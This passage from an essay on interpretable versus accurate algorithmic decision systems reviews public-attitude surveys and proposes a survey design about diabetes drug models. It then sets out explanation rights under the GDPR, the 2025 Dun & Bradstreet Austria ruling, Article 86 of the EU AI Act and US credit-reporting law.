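Most of these studies assume that accuracy measures the right thing. Nussberger and colleagues told participants that an accurate system was one that made correct decisions, such as correctly identifying which standby passengers urgently needed to board a flight. Wang and colleagues gave the share of "qualified" applicants whom a system wrongly rejected, as if everyone agreed on who was qualified. A real hiring model might instead learn to predict a proxy, such as how long people stay in the job. Someone who chooses accuracy in these surveys is choosing more correct decisions, which is better than getting more accurate predictions of a proxy.

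This assumption can hide a lot of disagreement, as Busch and colleagues' results show. Their next question asked patients which errors they would rather an AI made. Of the patients, 46.5 per cent preferred an AI that missed almost no diagnoses but often gave false alarms, 36.3 per cent preferred one that almost never gave false alarms but sometimes missed a diagnosis, and the rest wanted a balance. Patients who had just chosen between "high" and "higher" accuracy would therefore have disagreed about which model was more accurate in any sense that mattered to them.

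Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, came closer to asking about goals. About 9,000 Americans compared decision-makers on bail or bank loans. For each decision-maker, they saw the rate of crime or default and the rates of false positives among white people and among minorities. People cared about all of these, gave relatively low priority to fairness between the groups, and applied much the same standards to humans and algorithms. But the study did not vary whether anyone could understand the decision.

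A survey about a disputed goal could ask people with diabetes this question:

> Two computer models can help your doctor choose your next drug. Model A finds the drug that lowers blood glucose most for 80 patients in 100, but nobody can follow its rule. Model B does so for 75 in 100, and your doctor can read the whole rule. The developers of both models considered only glucose, not weight gain, side effects or cost. Which model should your doctor use?

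Researchers could show half the respondents the question without the two sentences about the developers' aim. If the people who knew about the omissions chose B more often, that would suggest they want a readable rule to protect against an incomplete goal. They might be mistaken, since B's rule would leave out weight gain just as A's does. The survey should therefore offer some people a third model, as accurate and as unreadable as A, that also predicts weight change and side effects separately. If most people picked that one, they would be objecting to the missing outcomes rather than the black box.

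### What the law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data-protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Ploug and colleagues noted in 2021 that this could mean anything from a notice that a computer had helped to the ability to reproduce every step. An explicit right to an explanation appears only in the law's non-binding preamble.

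The EU Court of Justice settled much of this in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment found her not creditworthy. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

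This ruling does not require an interpretable model. A lender can find out how a higher income would change a black box's answer by changing the income and running it again. An interpretable model does not satisfy the ruling by itself either, because a customer could not understand much from a regression with 165 weights. But the words "actually applied" are a problem for post-hoc explanations that do not match what the model computed. The right covers only decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly serious effects. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court counted a credit score as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A doctor who weighs a model's advice against other evidence would normally fall outside the rule.

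Article 86 of the EU's AI Act goes further in one respect by also covering decisions that people make using a system's output. If such a decision harms someone's health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An organisation can give this explanation without using an interpretable model. The article applies to the high-risk uses listed in one annex to the Act, including hiring and consumer credit. Medical devices come under a different annex, so the article would not usually cover a tool that recommends diabetes drugs.

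The start date of Article 86 is not entirely clear. The article's own date is 2 August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone the main rules for the listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027. The postponement concerns the chapter that defines and regulates high-risk systems, and Article 86 is in another chapter. Lawyers can therefore argue that the right already exists, or that it has little practical effect until the definition of high-risk systems applies.

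American law has required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit since long before modern machine learning. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its regulations, a lender must give the specific principal reasons for a refusal, or tell applicants that they can ask for them. The lender cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. But it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" can be a sufficient reason. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires lenders to disclose a credit score used in the refusal and the main factors that lowered it. Lenders may use black boxes under these laws if the reasons they give are the real ones.

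None of these duties clearly gives people the right to know what a model was trained to predict. Someone refused a loan might learn that a short employment history counted against them, but not whether the lender's model predicted missed payments or low profits. The AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to record what a system is designed to optimise, but only in technical documents for regulators. The EU has moved to postpone this duty along with others.
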